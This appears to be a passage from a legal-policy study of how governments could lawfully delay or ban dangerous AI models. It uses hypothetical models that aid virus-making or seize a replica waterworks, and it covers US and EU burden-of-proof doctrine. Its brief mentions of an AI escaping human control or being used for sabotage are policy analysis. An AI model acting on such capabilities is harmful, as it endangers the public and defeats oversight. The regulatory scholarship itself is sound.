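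### A bioweapon threshold crossed in the laboratory

The hardest case for these rules is a model with a very dangerous capability that no one is known to be planning to use. Suppose an American company has built a model called Osprey. In a controlled trial, novices who use it complete far more of the steps towards making a dangerous virus than novices without it, and the result crosses a threshold the government set in advance. The company has not released Osprey and is cooperative. The model has shown no sign that it would try to harm anyone, and no intelligence agency knows of a group that plans to use it.

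If imminence means closeness in time, Osprey poses no imminent threat. Before anyone could fall ill, the company would have to release the model, and a malicious person would have to get past its safeguards, obtain materials and probably spend months on laboratory work. Nobody could predict when any of this would happen. On the last-chance reading, whether the threat is imminent depends on what happens next.

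| What happens next | Is an attack close? | Is it the last chance to act effectively? | Would ordinary steps be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps Osprey on its servers and lets officials test it | No | No | Yes |
| The company plans to sell access in a month, with safeguards | No | Partly. Officials could have it switched off later but could not take back its answers | Probably, if the company first fixes any weaknesses that testers find |
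| The company will publish the weights on Friday | No | Yes | Only if an existing law allows a delay |
| An intruder reaches the systems that hold the weights | Possibly | Yes | Probably, if the company disconnects them at once |

In the first row there is no emergency, however alarming the trial was. Officials have time to repeat it, to get the company's promise in writing and to prepare hospitals and laboratories. In the second row, the sale is easier to reverse than publication, but it is riskier for Osprey than it would be for Heron, because cutting off a customer does not remove laboratory instructions he has already saved.

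The two readings give opposite results in the third row. No attack is in sight on Thursday, but by Saturday the government will have lost most of its power to prevent one, and a response after the first infections might save few of the victims. Even so, Osprey would fail Schmitt's test, which requires an attack that is almost certain to come. The case for an order has to rest on how little harm a short delay does compared with a war. If a second team has confirmed the trial and no similar model is already available to download, a 30-day delay in publishing seems justified. The same facts would not justify a national emergency declaration, since most of the powers it unlocks would not help keep the weights private.

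American officials might still struggle to find a statute to delay the release. The President could call Osprey an extraordinary threat under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but with no known foreign plotter, he would have to argue that foreigners' ability to download the weights makes the danger a foreign one. Even then, the Act's exemption for informational materials might prevent him from acting. The Stafford Act would fund preparations but not delay the release, and the workplace law would not apply. Another export control letter would be quickest, but it would have to arrive before Friday because, as Harvard Law Review points out, the export rules exclude software that is already widely available. A British minister would have a clearer legal route if Osprey's developer were in London. The approaching publication would make the case urgent, as Heron's was not in March,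 and the minister could use emergency regulations to forbid publication for up to 30 days, provided that both Houses of Parliament approved them within a week.

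## Would courts uphold an emergency based on technical findings?

If American officials ordered Osprey's developer to cancel Friday's release of the weights, the company could ask a federal judge on Thursday to block the order. The judge would probably know little about virology or AI, and would have to decide how far to trust the officials who did. Deference is a court's practice of accepting a government body's judgment instead of forming its own. American judges defer a great deal on some questions and hardly at all on others, so the company's chances would depend on which part of the order it challenged.

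A developer challenging an emergency order to stop a release could argue that the statute does not authorise the order, that the evidence does not support the finding of danger, or that stopping the release was unreasonable even if the danger was real. In 2024 the Supreme Court greatly strengthened the first argument but left the law on the other two mostly unchanged.

### Who decides what a statute means?

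In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute that was silent or ambiguous on the question in dispute, even if they would have read it differently. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that *Chevron* had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them, and that judges must now use their independent judgment to interpret statutes.

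If the Labor Secretary issued an emergency workplace standard that treated Heron as a "new hazard" to waterworks staff, a judge applying *Loper Bright* would decide whether Congress meant that phrase to cover a computer program that strangers might misuse. Under *Chevron*, a judge who found the phrase ambiguous might have had to accept the Secretary's reading. That reading would still carry some weight, but the Court wrote in *Loper Bright*, in a passage National Review reproduces, that an agency's view is especially useful if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has held it since. The Secretary's reading would not meet that description, because it would be the agency's first attempt to apply a 1970 law to a frontier model.

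Congress can still leave the judgment to officials if it does so in the statute, either by telling an agency to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The judge then decides how far the delegation extends and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within it. For example, a law that let the Secretary suspend any model that "the Secretary determines" poses an unacceptable risk of mass casualties would leave most of the decision with the Secretary. If the law instead let the Secretary seize "weapons", a judge would decide whether Heron was one.

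### How closely do judges check technical evidence?

*After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that courts must still give significant deference to an agency's fact-finding and discretionary choices after *Loper Bright*. The ruling therefore did not make judges responsible for settling scientific disputes.

The leading case on technical predictions is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed in permanent storage, would release nothing harmful. No such storage site existed, so nobody could test the assumption. The Supreme Court upheld it, partly because the commission had disclosed the uncertainties. The Court wrote that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its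 expertise "at the frontiers of science".

The Court went further in 2025, in a case about an environmental study for a proposed railway in Utah. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports that the Court ruled 8–0 that a lower court had failed to give the agency the substantial deference it was owed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) notes that earlier cases had reserved heightened deference for speculative, predictive or scientific judgments, but the justices extended it to almost every decision an agency makes in such a study, including what to cover. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* notes that the Court called the *Baltimore Gas* rule "black-letter administrative law", which suggests that deference on technical matters survived the end of *Chevron*.

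*Seven County* offers some encouragement to a government that wants to act on capability evidence, but the environmental law in that case only requires agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. An order against Heron would take a product away from its owner, and a judge may well demand more justification for that than for an omission from a study.

Courts also defer only under certain conditions. Under a 1983 case about car safety, judges set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A judge reviewing the Heron order would probably accept that the model took over the replica in seven of ten attempts, but could still strike the order down if officials never considered that a real waterworks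 has an operator monitoring its instruments.

The agency must also supply its own explanation. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to the government, partly reversed a ruling that had kept the Chinese drone maker DJI on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". According to Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026), the lower court had filled gaps in the Pentagon's reasoning with its own reasons. Despite the reversal, DJI stayed on the list while the case continued.

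### Asbestos and COVID-19

Emergency workplace standards are the nearest American precedent for an emergency order based on a technical finding. The Labor Department's safety agency, OSHA, can issue one for up to six months under a "grave danger" test. OSHA had used this power nine times before its standard on COVID-19 vaccination. Opponents sued over six of those nine standards, and the courts upheld only one of the six in full.

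In November 1983, OSHA cut the legal limit for asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. Everyone agreed that asbestos kills, usually decades after exposure. OSHA calculated that six months of exposure at the old limit would eventually cause about 80 deaths. In *Asbestos Information Association v. OSHA* (1984), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, accepted that 80 deaths would be a grave danger but did not accept the figure. OSHA had extrapolated it from studies of other workers using a chain of assumptions, and the judges thought outside experts should have had a chance to criticise such a projection before it became law. They also found that OSHA could have achieved much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules, for instance on respirators, and they blocked the standard. In 1986, after the ordinary procedure, OSHA set an even stricter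 limit of 0.2.

This precedent is a problem for people who would act on tests alone. Asbestos had already killed many thousands of people, and the judges still refused to let an agency skip public comment based on a projection of future deaths. A forecast of how many people would misuse Heron would rest on far less data. But the Fifth Circuit was reviewing a rule for a whole industry, where deaths from waiting months for comments would accumulate gradually. If a release were due on Friday, an order could work only before then, which would leave no time for comments.

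COVID-19 led to the opposite kind of case, in which the harm was beyond dispute. In November 2021, OSHA required employers with at least 100 staff to ensure that workers were either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. The rule covered about 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that over six months it would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospital admissions. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (January 2022), the Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three.

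The majority did not dispute the estimates. "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs," they wrote. They objected that Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, and people could also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sports events. The three dissenters thought the statute plainly covered a virus that spreads among people who share an office. On the same day, a 5–4 majority allowed a vaccination rule for about 10 million health workers, because another statute let the health secretary set safety conditions for hospitals that take federal money.

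So a disaster does not make an order lawful if no statute authorizes it. The pandemic had already killed more than 800,000 Americans by the time of the ruling. If Heron poisoned a town and the Labor Secretary then banned the model nationwide, the company could make the same argument as the employers and would probably win.

### When the President makes the finding

Courts review a president's findings differently from an agency's. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act therefore does not require him to compile a record, answer objections or explain himself, and nobody can use it to challenge his decision as arbitrary and capricious. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing a naval shipyard, the Court added that when Congress leaves a decision to the President's discretion,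 judges cannot review how he used that discretion. It also held that a claim that he exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim.

A president who wants to avoid scrutiny of a weak test result therefore has a reason to make the finding himself. This protects him less than it appears to, because people can sue the officials he relies on to carry out his orders.

Judges also decide which powers an emergency gives the president. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize the tariffs Trump had imposed after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). The Act lets a president "regulate" imports, but six justices distinguished this from the power to tax, which belongs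 to Congress (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. The decision invalidated two sets of tariffs, including those on Canada, Mexico and China (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026).

The majority's reasoning was about the power Trump claimed, so proving that the drug trade was deadlier than anyone thought would not have helped him. An AI order might do better under the same Act, because the Act also lets the President "prohibit" certain dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Cutting off a foreign customer looks much more like a prohibition than a tariff does. An order telling Heron's developer to retrain the model or install new safeguards would be harder to fit under any of the Act's verbs.

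Courts came closer to reviewing the facts in the 2025 disputes over the National Guard. One statute lets the President take control of a state's Guard in certain situations, including when he is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let Trump keep control of about 4,000 members of the California Guard in Los Angeles. The court rejected the government's argument that judges could not review his decision at all, but it asked only whether he had made a plausible assessment of the facts "within a range of honest judgment". It found that he had, because protesters had thrown objects at officers and damaged federal property.

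In October a federal judge in Oregon applied the same lenient test to Portland, where protests had been small for weeks, and found Trump's assessment "simply untethered to the facts". In December the Supreme Court refused, in an interim ruling, to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois. The justices again relied mainly on the statute. They thought "regular forces" probably meant the full-time military, and found that the administration had not shown it could lawfully use the military to enforce the law there. Trump then announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

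An AI emergency would easily pass the Ninth Circuit's test if a careful report from government testers supported it, but would be hard to defend under that test if the report contradicted it. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had told the White House that a model's safeguards were strong, a judge could reasonably ask what information the President had that his own experts lacked.

### Export controls and secret evidence

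Export control law gives officials more protection from the courts than any of these routes. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's export control decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company generally cannot argue that a letter like the one about Fable 5 was arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The exemption also covers the provision on which *Loper Bright* rests.

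A company can still bring constitutional claims, such as a violation of free speech or due process, and can argue that officials plainly exceeded the statute. The second argument rarely works, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. In its June lawsuit over Fable 5, Legion relied on the arguments about "release" and informational materials, according to Harvard Law Review. Both are legal arguments that Legion could make without the evidence it could not demand. The judge may have had little left to decide once Commerce lifted the controls.

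Officials can show a judge classified evidence without showing it to the company, so nobody with an interest in finding its flaws can examine it. A judge might read that a model "defeated" a power grid's defences in a classified exercise and not know to ask how many attempts it took.

The courts have set some limits. The D.C. Circuit required the State Department to show a group the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it as a terrorist organisation, unless officials could explain why early notice would harm security. In 2010 the court left open whether a listing could stand if it depended critically on evidence the group never saw. In August 2026, as Quinn Emanuel recounts, it held that the Pentagon had violated the rights of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, by relisting the company without notice or a chance to reply.

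In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices accepted that China could use the app to collect data on some 170 million Americans, without requiring proof that it had done so. They decided the case without the classified evidence the government had offered. This is probably the best precedent for acting on capability evidence, since the ability and opportunity to do harm were enough even though the law affected speech. But Congress itself had predicted the harm, after long deliberation, and written a statute to address it. An official who issues an emergency order hours after reading a test report has a much weaker claim to the courts' deference.

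### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to the first major rulings on national security measures against an American AI company, and those rulings conflict. In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon acted under two statutes, and challenges under each are heard in a different court, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

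Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), shows how closely a judge may examine a thin record. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The official was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to the intelligence under secretary. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from updates. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, he had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

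The statute also required Hegseth to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. He signed a sentence saying so, but Lin found nothing in the record suggesting that anyone had considered an alternative, such as not buying Claude. Government lawyers asked for extreme deference under *Baltimore Gas*, arguing that supply chain risk was a prediction within the Pentagon's expertise. Lin replied that even maximum deference could not help the government, because it had given no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its software. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

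The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform.

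The rulings differ partly because the statutes differ. The statute Lin applied covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which she read as aimed at covert acts. The one the D.C. Circuit applied covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, which can more easily include restrictions that a supplier imposes openly. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The judges also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

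Either ruling could still be overturned. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

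Even if the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, relying on it to support an order like the one against Heron would be risky. The Pentagon was choosing what to buy, and governments have far more freedom as customers than as regulators. Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon could pick any AI supplier it liked.

### What would the record have to contain?

The table compares the evidence a court would probably want for an order based on tests and for an order issued after a serious incident.

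| A judge's question | Order based on capability evidence | Order based on a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statute authorise it? | One that covers a threat or risk, and this kind of order | One that covers this kind of order. Laws that require actual damage or exposure may also apply |
| Is the danger real? | Test methods, failures as well as successes, a repeat by a second team, and some sign that people would misuse the model | Proof that the attack happened and that the attacker used this model |
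| Why this model? | A comparison with models already on the market | Evidence that the model made a difference and that someone could repeat the attack |
| Why not something milder? | A written account of the alternatives and why each would fail | The same |
| Why no notice first? | A dated event, such as a release on Friday | Attacks that are continuing or likely to resume |

An incident mainly makes the second row easier, because officials no longer have to defend a forecast that harm is possible. A judge who has seen photographs of a hospital ward will also be reluctant to rule against them. They still need a statute and a reason for choosing this measure. If they use the incident to justify an order against a different model, or against the same company's next one, they must again rely on capability evidence.

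For Osprey, officials should complete this record before they issue the order. The record should explain why a voluntary delay or a release to vetted researchers would not be enough. Officials should also give the company an unclassified summary and at least a few hours to respond. Lin treated paperwork that followed the decision as a sign of pretext, and under the DJI ruling even a sympathetic judge cannot supply the missing reasons later. On the public evidence, the June order against Anthropic would have failed most of these requirements if export control law had not exempted officials from them.

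The first hearing would matter most, because a short order can expire before a court decides the case. Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures within three weeks of the lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse Anthropic's emergency request, and 200 days from the original petition to decide the case. On that schedule, a 30-day delay of Osprey would have been nearly over when the court ruled on the emergency request and would have expired months before the final decision, even if it was unlawful.

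## Who must prove danger or safety in the regulation of hazards?

Osprey's developer, which owns the model and ran the trial, holds most of the evidence a judge would want. Regulators of chemicals, food and workplaces have faced the same problem for decades. Their laws deal with it through the burden of proof, the rule on who must show danger or safety and who loses if the evidence is unclear. When the science is thin, this rule can decide a case on its own. For example, if studies of a new solvent conflict, it stays off the market when the company must prove it safe but can be sold when the regulator must prove it dangerous.

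### The European precautionary principle

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012) bases EU environmental policy on the precautionary principle but does not define the principle. It also requires policymakers to consider the scientific data and the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Under the article, EU-wide rules can include clauses that let a member state take its own provisional measures, subject to inspection by the Union.

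The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the working definition. Officials may invoke the principle once someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists, after evaluating it as fully as they can, still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The Commission applied it to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. That scope would include Osprey's danger to health but not the danger from a model that could only empty bank accounts.

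The Commission thought officials should not justify inaction on the grounds that cause and effect had not been proven or the probability of harm had not been quantified. It wanted them to consider a minority scientific view if credible scientists held it. But it regarded the decision to act as political, and accepted that the right response might be to fund research, warn the public or do nothing. Any measure has to be proportionate and consistent with those taken in similar cases, and a total ban may be too much.

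Officials must also review the measure as evidence improves. The Commission tied the measure's duration to the state of knowledge and set no fixed limit, so a "provisional" measure can last for years if the research is slow. A 30-day limit on an order against Heron would be stricter.

The Commission rejected a general rule that products are dangerous until someone proves them safe, although people often describe the principle that way. Drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so the company must do the scientific work. For other products, consumers or public authorities may have to show the danger, and officials can shift the burden to the producer only case by case.

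### The Pfizer judgment

The leading court case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster. Doctors used related drugs to treat human infections, and scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people. Denmark banned the additive. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed across the EU.

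Pfizer, the world's only producer, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban and to suspend it in the meantime. According to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999), its president refused to suspend the ban, reasoning that Pfizer could still sell the product outside the Union, that the Council was due to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, and that public health must take precedence over economic considerations.

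Pfizer lost in the full ruling of 11 September 2002. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the judges did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious it would be, since making officials wait until people had suffered would defeat the purpose of precaution. But the judges held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". Within these limits, they left politicians wide discretion and checked only for obvious errors.

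The judges were stricter about procedure. Officials must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow from independent expert advisers. They may reject the advisers' conclusion, as the Council did, but must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The US order against Fable 5 would have had trouble meeting this condition. Anthropic says the government's own testers viewed the safeguards favourably. Officials published no technical reasons for overriding that view.

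If a second team had repeated Heron's March test, the result would be well beyond conjecture. Without experimental evidence, a warning that some future model might escape human control would probably not meet that standard. The Pfizer evidence was stronger than a laboratory result in one respect, because doctors had already observed antibiotic resistance around the world and the dispute was about whether the feed contributed to it. The judges also gave weight to how difficult resistance is to reverse, describing it as virtually irreversible, and irreversibility is the main argument for acting before a developer publishes a model's weights.

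### REACH: no data, no market

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and requires industry to produce the evidence. One of its articles is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its properties and uses. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and from 10 tonnes the company must also assess the substance's safety.

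Registration does not require a company to prove that its product is safe. The agency checks within about three weeks that the file is complete, but does not judge the quality of the data. It later examines only some files more closely. A company can therefore register a dangerous chemical if it describes the danger.

The burden of proof varies at later stages. Companies need permission to keep using a substance of very high concern once the EU puts it on a special list. To get permission, they must show either that they control the risks adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict a substance that is not on the list, officials must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. In an emergency, a member state can act at once under REACH if it has justifiable grounds for believing that urgent action is essential. The Commission then has 60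 days to approve the measure for a set period or order the state to withdraw it.

A similar law for AI would have required Heron's developer to submit its waterworks test before selling the model. The company would have broken the law by leaving out the test, whatever the result. This rule is much easier to enforce than a ban on dangerous models, because an inspector can see that a test is missing without deciding how dangerous the model is.

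### One in a billion and one in a thousand

American workplace law puts the burden of proof on the regulator. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little direct evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. It relied on a general policy that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone demonstrates otherwise, so employers had to reduce exposure as far as feasible.

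In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the lead opinion, but its passage on the burden of proof did not have a majority. He concluded that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit was at least more likely than not to pose a significant risk, and that it could not make industry prove that a safe level existed.

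Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant" risk. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly insignificant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act. He left the agency to judge risks between those odds and said that his test was not "a mathematical straitjacket".

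An industry witness in the case had calculated that exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that is about 1 in 2,000 for each worker, which falls between Stevens's examples of insignificant and significant risk but is far closer to the significant one. OSHA might have won by defending such a figure, but it had dismissed the calculation and argued that no precise estimate was possible. In 1987, after estimating the risk, OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million.

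OSHA had protested that this burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens disagreed. He wrote that the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could use assumptions that erred towards too much protection, if reputable scientists supported them. The benzene decision therefore gives little support to people who want to wait for a serious incident.

The "more likely than not" standard applied to whether the risk was significant, not to whether the harm would occur. An official could meet this standard by showing that Heron probably creates a 3% chance of a serious attack, without showing that an attack will probably happen. The benzene numbers do not transfer directly, because they describe one worker's chance of dying, while the Heron figure describes the chance of a single event that could injure a whole town.

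Other American laws allow more precaution because Congress worded them differently. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in petrol under that wording. The judges accepted that the agency had to work with predictions and conflicting evidence. They read "endanger" to cover a risk of harm, so EPA did not have to prove that lead from petrol had already injured people.

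### The asbestos ban that failed

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main American law on industrial chemicals, originally treated new chemicals very differently from those already on sale. A company had to submit a new chemical to EPA for review before selling it. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) recounts that the tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale could stay on the market without any testing. To restrict one of those, EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the "least burdensome" remedy that would give adequate protection.

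EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the danger was well known. It spent ten years on the rule, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 issued a phased ban on nearly all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of counting, and cost about $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, which had earlier blocked OSHA's emergency asbestos limit, struck down most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic but found EPA's analysis inadequate. The agency had compared a total ban only with no further action under the Act, without working out how many lives labels or controlled use would save. It had counted benefits over just 13 years, although asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and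 cited the uncounted later benefits to justify very expensive parts of the ban. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA had also refused to assess the likely substitutes, some of which cause cancer themselves.

The judges clarified in an order, printed in the Environmental Law Reporter, that the ban survived only for products already off the market. EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that section for decades afterwards. Many people concluded that if EPA could not use the law to ban asbestos, it could not use it to ban any chemical.

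Rothschild thinks they drew the wrong lesson. She argues from archival documents that EPA's asbestos ban failed because the White House budget office fought EPA over which agency should handle asbestos, and because EPA refused to quantify many of the harms. She thinks EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had. If she is right, a regulator can meet a heavy burden of proof, but only if it does the calculations. Officials who issue an order against an AI model would likewise have to consider whether customers would switch to a less safe one.

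### The 2016 reform and its backlog

Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* explains that EPA must now evaluate high-priority chemicals already in use and decide whether their risks are unreasonable. EPA may not consider costs in that decision, but it does when it chooses a remedy. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and let EPA order companies to run tests without first making a full rule. In March 2024, more than 32 years after EPA lost in court, it banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

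The reform also changed what happens when the evidence on a new chemical is unclear. Previously, a company could start production after 90 days if EPA had not objected. Now EPA must make a finding on every new chemical before production starts. If it lacks the information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical until the company supplies more.

This gives better protection, but slow reviews by the agency hold up sales. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that 571 submissions were waiting on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. The House and Senate each published a discussion draft of further changes early in the year, before EPA's power to collect fees from manufacturers was due to expire on 30 September (*Proposed TSCA Amendments*, 2026). The Senate's draft focuses on reviews of new chemicals and would extend the fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg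 Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Latham & Watkins considers it the more modest of the two and thinks its amendments are mostly meant to make those reviews more efficient.

In September 2025, EPA also proposed to judge each use of an existing chemical separately instead of issuing a single verdict on the whole chemical. The same choice arises with AI. A single verdict on Heron would cover both anonymous customers and the engineers who use it to repair waterworks. If officials judged each use separately, they could leave the engineers' access alone.

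### A separate power over imminent hazards

Ordinary rules under the Act take years, so Congress added a faster route in 1976. EPA can ask a federal court to order the seizure of an "imminently hazardous" chemical, or to make a company recall it or warn the public. To qualify, the chemical must present an imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury. The Act defines a risk as imminent if the injury is likely to occur before an ordinary rule could prevent it.

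Under this definition, imminence depends on how long the ordinary procedure takes. If making a rule takes three years, an injury that is likely within two years is imminent, even though two years is longer than the word usually implies. This suits AI better than a fixed period would, because models can change substantially while an agency writes a rule. A court applying the definition to Heron in April could reasonably compare the likely date of an attack with the date when new regulations could take effect.

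The government still bears the burden of proof. EPA must show that injury is likely, not just possible, and it must convince a judge before anyone has to stop selling the chemical. The government probably couldn't meet this test for Osprey on the day before its release, since no one is known to be planning to use it. EPA has rarely used the power even for chemicals.

The table compares the main systems.

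| System | Who produces the data? | What must someone show? | Who loses if the evidence is unclear? | Are measures provisional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU precautionary measures | Officials and their scientists, though they can make producers help | A risk with scientific support | Usually the producer | Yes, until knowledge improves |
| REACH registration | The producer | That the file is complete | The producer, if data are missing | Only emergency national measures |
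| US law on existing chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | Mostly EPA | Unreasonable risk, and that no milder remedy would do | The public | No |
| US law on new chemicals since 2016 | The company, with EPA able to demand more | Enough for EPA to judge the risk | The company | Often, until the company supplies data |
| US workplace limits | OSHA | A significant risk, more likely than not | Workers | Only emergency standards |

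The European systems are not stricter in every respect. A company launching a new chemical in the United States needs a finding from the EPA, whereas in the EU it mainly needs a complete file. The American and European systems differ most over products already on sale, for which American regulators have had to prove much more.

### Where the EU's AI Act puts the burden

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, even if it has harmed nobody. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, for instance after an alert from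 its panel of independent scientists.

Training computation serves much the same purpose here as tonnage does in REACH. Officials can check either number easily, and they use it in place of something harder to measure. Tonnage roughly indicates how many people a chemical will reach, and computation roughly indicates what a model can do. Computation doesn't indicate how many people will use the model or how well its safeguards work.

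The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds that the developer does not support the argument well enough, the model stays in the group. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must offer new reasons.

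Unclear evidence therefore counts against the developer at this stage. A developer that loses the argument can still sell the model, but it must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties resemble REACH registration much more than an emergency order.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,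 whichever is higher. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

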